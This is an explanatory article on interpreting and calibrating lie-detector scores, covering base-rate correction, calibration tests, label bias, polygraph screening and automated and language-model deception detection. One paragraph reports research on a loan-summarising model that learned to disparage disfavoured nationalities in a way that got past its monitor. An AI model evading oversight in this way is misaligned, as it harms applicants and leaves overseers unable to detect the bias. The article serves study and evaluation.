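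Other displays have no number. Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025) describes a demonstration of TruthOrLie.ai, which analyses tone, facial expressions and speech patterns. The company ran it on a 2007 television interview in which the baseball player Alex Rodriguez denied ever using performance-enhancing drugs. Four red bars flashed across the screen with the word "lie". Rodriguez admitted years later that he had used steroids, which fits the verdict. But a clip of someone who later confessed can show only that the app sometimes catches a lie, not how often four red bars appear when people are telling the truth.

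The company trained the app on videos of known lies. Its founder, Michael Breyer, says the app's accuracy was "constantly over 70%" in internal tests. That figure covers all the app's verdicts, so it isn't the chance that a four-bar answer is a lie. For example, if four bars appeared for 40 percent of lies and 5 percent of honest answers, a four-bar answer would have a 47 percent chance of being a lie when 1 in 10 answers is a lie, but a 7 percent chance when 1 in 100 is.

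Breyer suggests that a lawyer who sees four bars for an answer during a deposition (questioning under oath before a trial) might ask more questions about it. For this purpose the app only has to rank answers better than the lawyer could, and the bars don't have to correspond to any probability.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

If a tool's scores are calibrated probabilities in the setting where its developers tested it, they will be too high in a setting where lies are rarer. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with simulated data. Even the best possible classifier for the original setting needed correcting when the base rate changed, and a corrected classifier's scores matched the outcomes almost perfectly.

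The correction uses odds:

corrected odds = score's odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A calibrated score can be adjusted to a new base rate because it already contains the old one. By Bayes' theorem, the score's odds are the old base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the old base-rate odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the new base-rate odds gives the odds in the new setting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same rule for probabilities, which multiplies each category's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

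Take a tool that its developers built and calibrated on equal numbers of lies and honest statements, which gives base-rate odds of 1 to 1. It scores an office employee's statement at 14 percent, or odds of 14 to 86. In the office, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99:

14/86 × (1/99) / (1/1) = 14/8,514

That is a probability of about 0.16 percent, or roughly 1 in 600. The employee's statement is less likely to be a lie than the average statement in the office, so the score is evidence in her favour.

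A 14 percent that is already calibrated for the office needs no correction, and it means something very different. Dividing the score's odds by the base-rate odds gives the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

14/86 ÷ 1/99 ≈ 16

The tool's measurements were about 16 times as likely if the statement was a lie as if it was honest. This is strong evidence of deception, although the statement is still probably honest. A flag from the example detector is equally strong evidence, so both lead to a 14 percent probability of deception in the same office.

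Suppose the tool is calibrated for a fraud unit where 30 statements in 100 are lies. The base-rate odds are 30 to 70, and the likelihood ratio is (14/86) ÷ (30/70), or about 0.38. An honest statement was therefore about 2.6 times as likely as a lie to produce these measurements, which reduced the chance of a lie from 30 percent to 14.

| Score of 14 percent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|
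| Calibrated on half lies, used where 1 in 100 lie | 0.16 | 0.16% |
| Calibrated and used where 1 in 100 lie | 16 | 14% |
| Calibrated and used where 30 in 100 lie | 0.38 | 14% |

A manager who has learned that lies are rare might reduce every score she sees. If a score of 14 percent is already calibrated for her office, she would count the base rate twice, reduce the score to 0.16 percent, and dismiss a statement that deserves a second look. She can't avoid this mistake unless the developer tells her which base rate the score assumes.

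Correcting for the base rate matters for high scores too. The polygraph program CPS started from a 50 percent probability of deception, and the National Research Council found that PolyScore seemed to do the same. PolyScore's cut-off for a deceptive verdict was 95 percent. Even if that score was perfectly calibrated for an even split, the probability of deception falls to 16 percent where 1 examinee in 100 is lying and 2 percent where 1 in 1,000 is. The council found it unclear which starting probabilities and cut-offs were right for security screening, but suggested that a screening version might include a base rate to reflect how few examinees are deceptive.

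### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that only the proportion of lies differs between the old place and the new one, and that lies still produce the same pattern of measurements, as do honest statements. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the chance of deception for any given set of measurements does not. Suppose a program correctly gives expense claims higher scores than timesheets because more of them are false. If the office starts checking more expense claims, the base rate rises, but the chance that any particular claim is false stays the same. The scores are still right, so adjusting them for the higher base rate would make them too high.

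Errors in the original score also remain after the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error keeps the same size in log-odds, so if a score's odds were six times too high before the correction, they are six times too high afterwards. But the error in percentage points can grow a great deal. Suppose a tool built on data in which half the statements are lies gives a score of 99 percent to statements of which only 94 percent are lies. In the laboratory, the score is 5 points too high. After correction for the office, the 99 percent becomes 50 percent, when the right answer is about 14 percent. This matters in practice because classifiers are often overconfident. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that developers need to calibrate such scores to bring them closer to the true probabilities.

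Someone also has to know the new base rate, and in an office nobody has a list of the lies. One way to estimate it is to work backwards from the share of statements that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The example detector flags 5.75 percent of the office's statements, so the formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), which is 1 percent. But most of those flags are false alarms, and the estimate depends on the small remainder. If the false alarm rate in the office were 5.5 percent instead of 5, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of about 0.3 percent. The method works much better where lies are common.

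The hardest problem is that lies and honest statements often look different from one setting to another. Medical researchers call the equivalent in their field the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) give a hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients at a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients at its orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test detected 97 percent of infections and cleared 97 percent of uninfected patients. About 10 percent of the doctor's patients with symptoms of infection have a bacterial infection. Combining that base rate with the hospital's results gives a 78 percent chance of infection after a positive test. But a second study, in the general population, found that the same test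 detected only 72 percent of infections and cleared 92 percent of uninfected people, which lowers the chance to 50 percent at the same base rate.

The doctor used the right base rate both times. The hospital study made the test look better because it compared people who were clearly ill with people who clearly weren't, whereas a family doctor sees many borderline cases. Real measurements can vary as much. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17 in patients with lower blood pressure but 3.8 in those with higher.

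Lie detectors are also used on borderline cases. An employee may lie only by leaving out an awkward detail or rounding up her hours. If her lie looks more like an honest statement than the laboratory volunteers' lies did, the likelihood ratio from the laboratory is wrong for her, and changing the base rate won't correct it. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on data from the population it is meant for.

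## How can anyone check that 14 percent means 14 in 100?

To check a score of 14 percent, someone has to collect many statements that the tool scored at about 14 percent and find out how many were lies. A single case can't settle the matter. If an employee with that score turns out to be lying, the score may still have been right, since about 14 in every 100 such statements should be lies. Weather forecasters were counting this way a century ago. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts (53 percent) that gave a 40 to 49 percent chance of rain. Those forecasts may have been slightly low, although 15 are too few to be sure.

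### The calibration test

The tester sorts statements whose truth she already knows into bins by score. For each bin, she plots a point with the average score along the bottom and the share of lies up the side. If the tool is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high, and a point above it means they are too low. Statisticians call this plot a reliability diagram.

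Suppose a tool scores 100 statements at 10 percent, and 10 of them are lies. It scores another 100 at 70 percent, and 40 of those are lies. The point for the low scores is on the diagonal, and the point for the high scores is 30 percentage points below it.

Real tools produce many different scores, so the tester has to group them into bins, and her choice of bins can change the result. A bin from 10 to 20 percent treats scores of 11 and 19 alike, so if the 11s are too low and the 19s too high, the errors can cancel out. Narrower bins avoid this but hold fewer cases. She could instead put the same number of statements in each bin, but in the office, where most scores should be near zero, the top bin might then include everything from 3 to 95 percent.

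### Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a lie as 1 and an honest statement as 0:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is zero. In the example, each of the 10 lies given a score of 10 percent contributes (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and each of the 90 honest statements with that score contributes 0.01. At 70 percent, each of the 40 lies contributes 0.09 and each of the 60 honest statements contributes 0.49. The total is 42, and dividing by the 200 statements gives a Brier score of 0.21.

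Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average score − share of lies|

Here it is 0.5 × |0.10 − 0.10| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.40|, which is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score of a tool that doesn't use the evidence. In the example, 50 of the 200 statements are lies, so such a tool would give every statement a 25 percent probability of being a lie. Its Brier score would be 0.1875, which is better than the original tool's 0.21. The original tool's scores are still informative, because lies are four times as common among its high scores as among its low ones. If the developer replaces 70 percent with 40 percent, the tool's Brier score becomes better than 0.1875.

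| Scores | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 70% (original) | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 25% for every statement | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 10% or 40% (corrected) | 0.165 | 0 |

Silva Filho and colleagues explain how to split the Brier score into two parts. Calibration loss comes from scores that don't match the outcomes. It is 0.045 for the original tool, and the correction removes it. Refinement loss comes from giving lies and honest statements the same score. It is 0.165 here, and changing the percentages can't reduce it.

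### Why a low error can mislead

In the office, 1 statement in 100 is a lie, so a tool that gives every statement a score of 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.0099. But it is useless to a manager deciding which statement to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that state the same confidence in every answer.

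A tester therefore has to measure ranking as well. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, counting ties as half. Guessing and the tool that always answers 1 percent both get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. *HalluScan* (2026) found that the best-calibrated detector of hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up, had an ECE of 0.083 after correction but an AUROC of only 0.527, while a poorly calibrated detector reached 0.638.

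An average can also hide large errors in the few scores that anyone acts on. Suppose a tool gives 9,800 of the office's 10,000 statements a score of 0.5 percent, and 49 of them are lies, as the score implies. It gives the other 200 a score of 90 percent, but only 51 of those, or 25.5 percent, are lies, so the high scores are 64.5 points too high. Because they make up only 2 percent of all statements, the ECE is just 1.3 points. The Brier score is also small, at 0.017, but it is worse than the 0.0099 for answering 1 percent every time.

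Developers can avoid this by publishing the result and the number of cases for every bin. Some report the largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error, which would be 64.5 points here. But a bin with few cases can show a large gap by chance.

### How many cases a test needs

Even if 14 percent is exactly right, the share of lies will vary from one sample to the next. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share, so the number of cases needed for a given margin is:

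cases = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) / margin²

For a share of 14 percent and a margin of 3 points, the tester needs 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.03², or about 514 cases that scored about 14 percent. If 1 statement in 50 gets that score, the tester has to run the tool on about 25,700 statements to find them. The office's 10,000 statements would provide only 200 such cases, which gives a margin of nearly 5 points.

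Many tests are much smaller than this. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. They generated the outcomes so that the model's predictions were correct. Even so, the studies' calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30 percent of patients deteriorating when the predicted risk was below 5 percent, and from about 60 to 100 percent when it was 90 percent.

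One rule of thumb calls for at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it before drawing a calibration curve. In the office example, collecting 200 lies would require 20,000 statements. Riley and colleagues treat the rule only as a starting point, partly because precision also depends on how the scores are spread. A test with 200 lies could still have hardly any statements scored near 14 percent.

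### Finding out who lied

A computer can easily score 25,700 statements, but somebody then has to establish whether each of the 514 was a lie. The record of that answer is called a label, and for real lies it is often missing. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reviews a method that looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime, and it found only two published studies of the method's validity with real suspects. Counting every unconfirmed case as honest doesn't solve the problem. If investigators uncover only half the lies, a tool's 14 percent can be exactly right and yet only 7 percent of the statements given that score will be counted as lies.

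Polygraph researchers often rely on confessions to confirm guilt, but a failed test can help produce a confession. The National Research Council gives a hypothetical example in which 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph and 200 fail. Police obtain confessions from 30 percent of those who failed (60 people) and 10 percent of those who passed (10 people). A researcher who studied only these 70 confirmed cases would conclude that the test catches 86 percent of guilty suspects, when it catches 67 percent.

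The polygraph profession disputes how far this argument goes. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), in the American Polygraph Association's journal, criticises a more extreme version by the psychologist William Iacono, in which a test no better than chance looks highly accurate. It objects that Iacono seems to have worked backwards from that result to his assumptions. The council's example needs much weaker assumptions, because the bias arises whenever guilty suspects confess more often after failing than after passing. Its size depends on how much more often they do so.

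Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose screening results look abnormal, so they learn little about the rest. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. But if disease is as common in the patients who had no biopsy, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have it, so the scan caught only about 57 percent of all cases.

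That correction assumes doctors chose patients for biopsy based on the scan result alone. It is also unstable when few missed cases turn up. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases, the corrected hit rate would be 77 percent, and if they had found one, it would be 87 percent.

The office would have the same problem. Suppose it investigates all 575 flagged statements, finds the 80 lies, and then checks a random 500 of the 9,425 statements that the detector passed. Only 20 of those 9,425 are lies, so the check should find about one. If it finds one, the estimated hit rate is 81 percent, close to the true 80 percent. If it finds two, the estimate is 68 percent, and if it finds none, the detector appears to catch every lie.

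An office that investigates only scores above 50 percent can't learn whether 14 percent is right. It needs to check a random sample of statements at every score, all in the same way. If flagged employees face a full inquiry while the others get a quick look at their paperwork, the labels aren't comparable. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the bias from such differences can go in either direction.

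To get around the shortage of labels, the National Research Council suggested training actors to lie or tell the truth and sending them for polygraph tests among real job applicants. The researchers would know which actors were lying, though actors may not lie the way real applicants do. The council also suggested filing away real test results, without acting on them, until the truth emerged by other means.

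Even a complete record of what an AI model did may not show whether it was being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They discuss a model that was trained to summarise loan applications, and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities but penalised for mentioning nationality. The model began describing applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. This could have been a plan to conceal information or just a habit that training had reinforced, and only a plan would count as strategic deception.

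### Recalibrating the scores

If a tool ranks cases well but its percentages are wrong, a developer can fit a rule that converts the old scores into better ones. The developer needs labelled cases that played no part in building the tool. A method called Platt scaling puts each score *s* through an S-shaped curve:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w × s + b)))

The developer chooses *w* and *b* to fit the labelled outcomes. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it can work with fairly little data, but only if the true relationship has roughly this shape. It suits scores that are too close to the middle of the scale. Silva Filho and colleagues show that it fits overconfident scores poorly and can worsen scores that were already calibrated.

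When an event is rare, developers often discard most of the ordinary cases so that a tool can learn from a more even mix, which makes its scores far too high in use. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) shows that Platt scaling generally improves such scores but can't fully correct them, even if the original model was perfect. The right correction multiplies the odds by a constant, as in the base-rate formula, while Platt scaling fits an S-curve to the raw percentages, which has a different shape.

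Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of deception. Suppose three bins of equal size, with scores of 10, 20 and 30 percent, contain 5, 12 and 8 percent lies. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method pools those bins and gives both a score of 10 percent. It can follow any rising pattern, but in a small sample it also follows chance variation. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017), which deals with loans, says that isotonic regression generally beats Platt scaling only when there is enough data to prevent such overfitting. Pooling also gives cases with different original scores the same new score, and the method can turn the lowest and highest scores into 0 and 100 percent.

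Platt scaling and isotonic regression reproduce any errors in the labels. If the labels record confessions rather than deception, the new scores will estimate the chance of a confession.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

Recalibration requires labels from the place where people will use the tool. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) offers a method that doesn't need these labels when only the base rate has changed. The method starts with the old base rate as its estimate of the new one. It corrects every score for that estimate, averages the corrected scores to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

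In the laboratory, where half the statements are lies, a flag from the example detector means a 94.1 percent chance of a lie and a pass means a 17.4 percent chance. In the office, the detector flags 5.75 percent of statements, so the average chance is 21.8 percent, which becomes the new guess for the base rate. Adjusting the chances to that base rate and averaging again gives 9.9 percent, and repeating the step gives 5.8 percent. The guesses eventually settle at 1 percent, the true rate.

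The procedure didn't require anyone to label office statements, but it relies on the laboratory's error rates, as does the simpler estimate from the share of statements flagged. Its answer would be wrong if the office's false alarm rate differed from the laboratory's.

The original scores must also be fully calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes that weaker forms of calibration aren't enough. Temperature scaling, a common repair that adjusts a model's confidence with a single number, can fall short. When *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) tested it, the average predictions still differed systematically from the true proportions, even on new data of the same kind.

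Finally, the tool has to be reasonably accurate. A tool that gave every laboratory statement 50 percent would be calibrated in the laboratory, but in the office the procedure would start at 50 percent and stay there.

### Are language models' stated probabilities calibrated?

A language model can state a probability that nobody has checked against outcomes. Most tests of such figures measure the model's confidence in its own answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each of their answers was to be right. Guessing at random and always saying 25 percent would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,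 scored 0.367.

A stronger model was badly overconfident on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open when it gave its estimates. Its estimates for those 87 averaged 61.7 percent, but it settled only 9, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 percent every time.

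The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. Letting it choose the problems probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a list of problems a model expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of 5. Deception scores produced the same way would rarely be 14 percent. Models' internal activity may contain better figures. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy there, but it was almost unrelated to the activity behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal estimate reduced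 calibration error substantially.

*WOLF* tested probabilities of deception directly, using the suspicion scores that AI agents gave one another in 100 games of Werewolf. Depending on the agent's role, the Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 and the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.58. These Brier scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50 percent, however common lying was.

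The labels in this experiment are weak because the speakers themselves reported whether each statement was deceptive. Ordinary villagers, who have no secret role to hide, labeled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, and many admitted to hedging or leaving things out. The paper also gives conflicting totals for the share of statements that were deceptive, 69.4 percent by one count and 40 percent by another. The agents did worse than always guessing 50 percent would have at either rate, but nobody could recalibrate their scores without knowing which rate was right.

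## How well do automated lie detectors work on people?

Programs that analyse what people say or write are right about three times in four when half the statements in a test are lies. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 3,653 models from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent. That is slightly better than psychologists achieve when they score transcripts by hand for features such as the amount of detail. If a program were that accurate on both lies and honest statements, about 3 percent of the statements it flagged in the office would be lies, because 1 statement in 100 there is a lie.

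Newer technology has added little. Language models that researchers had trained further on examples of lies did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, did about a point worse. (The review covers work published up to March 2025, so it leaves out the newest models.)

Differences in how researchers collected and labelled their data mattered more. Only 12 percent of the reports used fully verifiable statements, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In another 26 percent, researchers inferred who was lying, for example from a court's decision or the impressions of people hired to judge. Researchers tested fewer than a quarter of the models on a separate dataset, where accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average. The drop can be much larger. Loconte and colleagues cite a model that learned to detect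 false opinions but failed to detect false statements of intention.

A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fake ones, so a program could do well by learning how the two groups write, without learning anything about lying.

The review also shows that when 90 percent of a test set belongs to one class, the average model gets 83.6 percent right. That fails Meehl and Rosen's standard, since always picking the larger class would get 90 percent right.

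### Videos from real trials

Laboratory volunteers have little to lose if caught lying. To study lies with serious consequences, Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, in *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data*, collected 121 video clips of defendants and witnesses, 61 deceptive and 60 truthful, averaging 28 seconds. Two people noted each speaker's facial expressions and head and hand movements. The researchers then trained classifiers on these notes and on counts of the words in the transcripts.

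The classifiers' reported accuracy ranged from 60 to 75 percent. The top figure, 75.2 percent, is 91 of 121 clips, and with so few clips the margin of error is about 8 points either way. It came from one type of classifier using all the features. A second type using the same features got 50.4 percent, the same as calling every clip deceptive. Three human judges who watched the full videos got between 54 and 60 percent.

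The testing method may have raised the classifiers' accuracy. The researchers held out one clip at a time and trained on the other 120, but the clips came from only 56 speakers. The training data could therefore have included other clips of the speaker being tested, and a classifier might have relied on her vocabulary or the details of her case.

The labels came from trial outcomes. If a jury found a defendant guilty, the researchers took deceptive clips from the defendant and truthful ones from witnesses in the same trial. A classifier could score well on such clips by distinguishing defendants from witnesses. Verdicts can also be wrong, and some of the dataset's truthful clips show people whom courts had convicted and later exonerated.

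Rada Mihalcea, one of the researchers, said in Popular Science's *Here's how an AI lie detector can tell when you're fibbing* that an error rate of 25 percent was too high for use in practice. She thought such a program might flag something unusual in a statement so that a person could ask more questions.

Later video collections are larger, but lies are at least as common in them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare six of these collections in *DecepGPT*, and between 50 and 82 percent of the clips in each are deceptive. The largest, which they built, has 1,695 clips from four countries' versions of the television game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which two of every three contestants are impostors.

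### Asking a language model for a verdict

A police force or an employer could skip the training and ask a chatbot whether someone is lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested this in 12 studies with gemini-1.5-flash, an old Google model. *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the model judged in the role of more than 19,000 invented personas and caught 85.8 percent of lies in one study.

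The model's hit rate of 85.8 percent is higher than the example detector's 80 percent. But the model recognised only 19.5 percent of truths, so its false alarm rate was 80.5 percent. The likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict is 85.8 divided by 80.5, or about 1.07. In the office, the model would flag about 8,055 of the 10,000 statements, and a flag would raise the chance of a lie only from 1 percent to 1.07 percent.

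A judge biased toward calling statements lies does worst where most people are honest. In the preprint of *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, a model judged a set of interviews that human judges had assessed with more than 70 percent accuracy. The model did worse than chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9 percent when the researchers used a realistic proportion of liars. On statements about friends, the model was biased toward truth. It called 72 percent of them truthful and had its best accuracy, about 58 percent.

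Newer models have not done much better at this task. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements from five datasets, some of them transcripts of the courtroom clips. They gave the models the principles of one of seven theories of deception and, in half the runs, relevant passages from that theory's literature. Accuracy was 54.5 percent with the passages and 54.6 percent without them.

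Of the 700 statements, 416 were honest, so a program that always answered "truthful" would have been right 59.4 percent of the time. None of the seven theories reached that accuracy on average. Claude was the most accurate of the four models and the most likely to judge statements truthful.

The choice of theory had a large effect on how often the models answered "lie", as three of the theories show.

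| Theory | What it holds | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and listeners normally believe them | 12.8% | 11.3% | 1.1 |
| Details and complications | Honest accounts are more detailed and more complicated | 64.6% | 45.2% | 1.4 |
| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that someone could check | 78.3% | 60.6% | 1.3 |

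In effect, each theory set a different threshold, and the highest hit rate came with the most false alarms.

These were hard conditions because the models had only the text, with no examples to learn from and no outside evidence. Markowitz and Levine note that evidence and confessions are the best ways to detect a lie, and they conclude that such models are not ready for forensic use.

### What the 94 percent result needed

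*Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, August 2026) reported a much higher figure after analysing transcripts from the Miami University Deception Detection Database. For the database, 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, first honestly and then pretending to dislike the first person and like the second. Human observers who watched the videos could tell truth from lies only 51.8 percent of the time.

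The blog's author ran the transcripts through Ministral-3-8B, a small open language model, and trained one probe on its internal activations for statements of liking and another for statements of disliking. Accuracy rose as the author supplied more information.

| What the method had to work with | Correct |
|---|---|
| One statement | 238 of 318 statements (74.8%) |
| A truth and a lie of the same kind by the same speaker, to tell apart | 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%) |
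| The same, plus that speaker's other two statements, labelled true or false | 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%) |

The author calls the last result provisional because information about the answers may have leaked into the training data. The probes still did far better than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a much larger model, which got 69.2 percent of the pairs right when asked directly to judge them.

The 87 and 94 percent figures measure how often the method picked out the lie from a pair of statements in which exactly one was a lie. This is a ranking test, similar to AUROC, with a base rate of one half built in, so the figures are not hit rates. An employee in the office makes only one statement about where she spent Tuesday, and there is no honest version to compare it with.

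The author replies that investigators could often collect earlier statements by the same person and find out which were true. That seems plausible for a suspect in a long fraud inquiry, but much less so for a traveller in a passport queue. Even with those earlier statements, the investigator would not know in advance that one of two new statements was false.

Even a detector that really did classify 94 percent of lies and 94 percent of honest statements correctly would flag 594 of the office's 9,900 honest statements, along with 94 of its 100 lies. Only 13.7 percent of its flags would be right. That is almost the same as for the example detector, which catches a smaller share of lies but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest statements instead of 6.

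Comparing the two probes showed a further limit. The pattern that separated true from false statements of disliking was unrelated, or even slightly opposed, to the pattern for statements of liking. The method seems to detect how the speaker feels about the person, so it exposes a lie only when the lie is about that feeling and would be little help with, for example, a false expense claim.

### How common is lying where people use detectors?

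The National Research Council wrote that base rates are "never known" for any type of screening, but it gave rough bounds. In criminal investigations, where police test people they already suspect, the base rate of guilt is usually above 10 percent. The council thought major threats almost certainly made up far less than 1 percent of staff at US security agencies. It counted one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. If there had actually been ten, the base rate would be 1 in 10,000, and about 1 in 600 of the example detector's flags would be correct.

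The answer also depends on which lies count. The council expected disclosures of classified information to be far more common than espionage, particularly if they include what employees tell their partners in private. The base rate in a polygraph programme could therefore be high for one question and tiny for the next.

Even rough bounds on how often people lie at borders, in insurance claims and in job interviews are hard to find, because the organisations learn mainly about the lies they catch. An insurer can count the claims it rejects as fraudulent, but not the false claims it pays. A border service doesn't check afterwards whether most travellers told the truth about their plans. Employers check some of what candidates tell them, such as degrees and dates, but rarely the rest. The rate also depends partly on what counts as lying, such as whether to include a candidate who exaggerates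 her part in a project.

Surveys give some indication of how often people lie. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent reported none, and about 5 percent told almost half of all the lies. Levine built truth-default theory partly on the idea that most people are honest most of the time. However, people may under-report their lies in a survey, and how often they tell white lies to friends is a poor guide to how often they lie to a customs officer.

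If lying in the office is equally uneven, the detector's 14 percent precision averages over two groups with very different rates of lying. Suppose 1,000 employees make ten statements each, and 50 of them tell half of the 100 lies. Those 50 people lie in 10 percent of their statements, and 64 percent of the flags on them are right. The other 950 lie in about 0.5 percent of their statements, and only 8 percent of the flags on them are right. The office can't apply these two figures without knowing who the frequent liars are, but it has a reason to check a person's record before assuming that a flag has a 14 percent chance of being right.

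### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In the best-known calculation for a real screening programme, the National Research Council imagined polygraph tests of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and worked out the results for two thresholds.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
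| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, an agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the second, it would investigate only 41, but eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs and their access to secrets. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify even more of them correctly.

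These figures overstate the polygraph's performance because the council assumed an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90, which it thought higher than polygraph tests achieve in real screening. Its evidence came from 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. A volunteer who has just stolen a planted wallet knows which question she must lie about, but an employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not be sure of the true answer.

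Agencies seem to prefer a threshold closer to the second. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph tests, or 3 percent, led to a significant response or useful information. The council inferred that most people who posed a major threat would pass such a test. It gave the example of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. If he had taken three tests during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before a test exposed him, even if he hadn't tried to beat the machine.

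With the second threshold, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245, which gives an agency little reason to stop monitoring that employee. Yet officials at several agencies told the council that they regarded anyone who passed as cleared.

### From the border to the Pentagon

iBorderCtrl, the EU trial that gave an honest reporter a score of 48, was supposed to detect lies before travellers left home. Popular Science quotes the European Commission, which described a system that "analyses the micro-expressions of travellers", meaning facial expressions that last a fraction of a second. The project ended in 2019 and did not become a routine border check. Its main published test, with 32 role-playing volunteers, could not have shown how often real travellers lie or how the system would do on them.

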